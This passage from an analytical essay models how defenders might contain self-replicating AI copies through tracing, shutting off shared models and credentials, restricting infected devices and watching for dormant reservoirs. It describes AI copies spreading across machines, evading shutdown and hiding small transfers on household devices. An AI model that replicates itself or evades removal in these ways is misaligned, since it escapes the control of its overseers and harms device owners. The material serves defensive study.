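Defenders who find a copy can trace it to its parent, and then find the parent's other offspring. Tracing backwards is especially useful when spread is uneven, because prolific copies have more offspring through which defenders could find them. The parent of a randomly chosen copy has started R + σ²/R copies on average. At R = 0.8, this average is 1.8 with even spread and 9.8 with k = 0.1. In the uneven case, tracing one copy to its parent therefore exposes almost nine siblings on average.

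Tracing also makes it much easier to catch a cascade before it grows large. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of noticing each copy when it starts, but can trace and stop the entire cascade as soon as they notice one. A cascade reaches n copies only if they miss the first n−1, which has a probability of 0.99^(n−1). The chance that a given cascade reaches 500 copies is therefore at most 0.7%, and the chance that it reaches 1,000 is at most one in 23,000, whatever the values of R and k. With R = 0.8 and k = 0.1, this combination of detection and tracing lowers the chance of reaching 500 copies from 0.07% to about 0.0005%.

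Finding and removing copies comes closest, among the measures on outside machines, to the fixed budget that an operator can enforce inside a managed system, but it is much less dependable. If defenders can trace each link 80% of the time, they can follow a chain of five links about a third of the time. The copies they have not reached keep spreading while they trace. The formula also assumes that each copy has an independent chance of being noticed. Copies that use the same method of hiding may all escape the same monitor, in which case a larger number of copies would not make detection more likely.

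Tracing copies across organisations requires records that nobody currently has a duty to share with outsiders. A hosting company may know which account rented a server, while another company holds the log of where the login came from. The two would have to compare records within days for the calculation above to be much use.

### Cutting off what the copies share

Copies that depend on one hosted model or one credential are the easiest to stop, because the provider can cut them all off together. In that case, how long the provider takes to act matters more than R. If each copy starts an average of 0.4 others a day, and lifetimes are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten days, the expected number running grows by about 35% a day. One introduction leads to an expected 20 running copies after ten days, 400 after 20 days and 8,100 after 30. Twenty copies are a routine problem for a provider,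 but waiting another 20 days makes the expected outbreak about 400 times as large.

Copies that spread more slowly give the provider more time. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that a network of household devices might take days to double in size. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a week's delay multiplies it by about five.

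A shut-off may not reach every copy. Suppose the provider acts after 20 days, but 5% of the 400 copies can switch to another model. About 20 survive, and at the same growth rate they are back to 400 in ten days. A second shut-off will do less, because the survivors and their descendants can already switch models. Several providers acting on the same day would leave fewer survivors than the same providers acting in turn.

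When defenders can identify the credentials involved, these are a better target than the model, because withdrawing a model also cuts off its legitimate users. Defenders can also target other shared services. Most tests in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on an outside service that helped the instruction pass from file to file. The paper notes that strict limits on outbound connections would remove that route. The instruction could then spread only if the assistants reproduced it from memory, which they did less accurately.

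An open model that runs on captured devices has no provider. Anthropic says such a replicator would be hard to shut down "since there's no centralized point to shut off", The Korea Times reports. The model's developer can't rely on built-in refusals either. Chris Canal, whose company worked with the research group FAR.AI to test ways of removing safeguards from open models, told Engadget that no robust safeguards exist so far.

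But copies in a real botnet may depend on one another more than Anthropic's description suggests. Bailey expects most devices in an AI botnet to hold only a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. This makes each infection smaller and harder to see, but if a few machines direct thousands of others, finding and removing those few can stop the rest for a time, as with the captured GPU machines in the Toronto experiment.

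### Whether copies are too large to hide

Geo News reports that sceptics argue AI models are too large to move efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power to run independently. O'Reilly made a similar point about the 100-gigabyte transfers in Palisade's experiment. If every new copy causes a transfer of that size, an alert network owner can find it within hours, and R stays low no matter how capable the model is.

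The argument is strong for the largest models. The terabyte of weights in the earlier example, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes about 22 hours to move over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A model with nine billion parameters takes up 18 gigabytes at the same precision and moves in 24 minutes. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter reduces that to 4.5 gigabytes and six minutes. Few people would notice a transfer of that size on a television box that streams films every evening.

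An agent that uses a hosted model can spread without copying the model's weights. It only has to copy the text that defines it, which is about 50 kilobytes according to *Personality Self-Replicators*, and no monitor will find a transfer that small. But the model's provider can still refuse the agent's requests.

It is hard for a copy to be both inconspicuous and independent of a provider. Large open models need no provider, but they are conspicuous and few machines can run them. Hosted agents leave almost no trace on the network, but their provider can stop them. Small open models avoid both weaknesses, though for now they are the least capable of spreading. Model size will limit spread less as small models improve, so Anthropic's forecast for models of 30 billion parameters or fewer matters more for containment than progress at the frontier.

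A copy's activity can reveal it, as well as its size. A model running all day uses processor time and electricity, and a copy that looks for targets makes unusual network connections. These signs are useful only if somebody is looking for them, and nobody monitors most household devices for them.

### Cleaning up devices that nobody watches

Botnets such as Kimwolf show how large an infection can become on neglected machines. Even a small number of these machines can keep R above one when defenders do well elsewhere. For example, if each copy makes 0.4 new copies a day and lasts one day on a watched machine but 100 days on a neglected one, R is above one when more than 1.5% of copies land on neglected machines.

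Machine owners have little reason to remove copies. At R = 0.8, removing a copy before it spreads prevents four others on average, all on other people's machines. The owner therefore gets only about a fifth of the benefit, and at R = 0.95 only a twentieth. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that firms underinvest in prevention, and that the shortfall grows with how far a failure at one firm would spread.

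Internet providers are better placed to act than owners. Anthropic proposes that providers notify customers with infected devices and restrict those devices to a short list of safe websites. According to Engadget, providers did this against Mirai "to great effect", though the article gives no figures. The restriction should work faster than asking people to clean their devices, because it immediately stops the copy from spreading, even if the owner takes months to remove it. The formula for R uses the time until the copy can no longer reach new targets.

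A restricted device is still infected, so the copy can start spreading again if the provider lifts the restriction too early or the owner takes the device to another network. Cleaning a device without fixing the flaw leaves it open to another copy getting in the same way.

### Cascades that restart

A cascade can seem to be over while something that could restart it survives. Epidemiologists call a place where an infection persists a *reservoir*. For AI copies, this could be a switched-off computer, a backup, an assistant's memory or a shared file. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes files as durable carriers because they outlast the session in which an assistant wrote them. Deleting an infected assistant does not remove the files it has already sent out.

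Reservoirs raise R, and a count of running copies will miss this increase. Suppose each copy directly starts an average of 0.8 others. It also has a 30% chance of leaving a dormant copy, and half of the dormant copies eventually restart. Each copy then leads to an average of 0.95 others, and the average cascade has 20 copies, compared with five if there were no dormant copies. Most of the 15 extra copies may appear long after defenders have stopped looking.

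How long defenders need to keep watching depends on how long copies stay dormant. If a dormant copy has the same chance of restarting each day, and the average wait is 100 days, it has a 5% chance of still being dormant after 300 days. With ten such copies, defenders would have to wait about 530 days to be 95% sure that none was still dormant.

A large reservoir of dormant copies is a steady source of introductions. Suppose the reservoir holds 100 copies, one restarts each day on average, and new dormant copies replace those that restart. If R = 0.8 and each copy runs for two days, each restart produces a cascade of five copies on average, including the restarted one, so about ten copies are running on a typical day. The population persists even though every cascade ends, because restarts keep beginning new ones. In Cadotte's simulation of a combined defence, a continuing outside source also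 kept the population from dying out, although the defence limited its size.

Defenders can delete infected files and backups, or make sure that a restarted copy has nothing to run on. An expired credential disables every dormant copy that depends on it, including those in places nobody has searched. Patching an old flaw similarly blocks dormant copies that rely on it, though a copy that can read new security warnings may find another flaw.

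Anthropic's researchers doubt that removal will always succeed. They recommend making systems harder to spread through, but also preparing for a world where replicators "are here to stay", according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. One possible form they describe is a slow, distributed "digital slime mold" living on insecure machines. If the researchers are right, defenders will need to plan for a permanent low level of infection, as they already do with botnets, and keep enough staff and monitoring to stop the occasional cascade that grows large.
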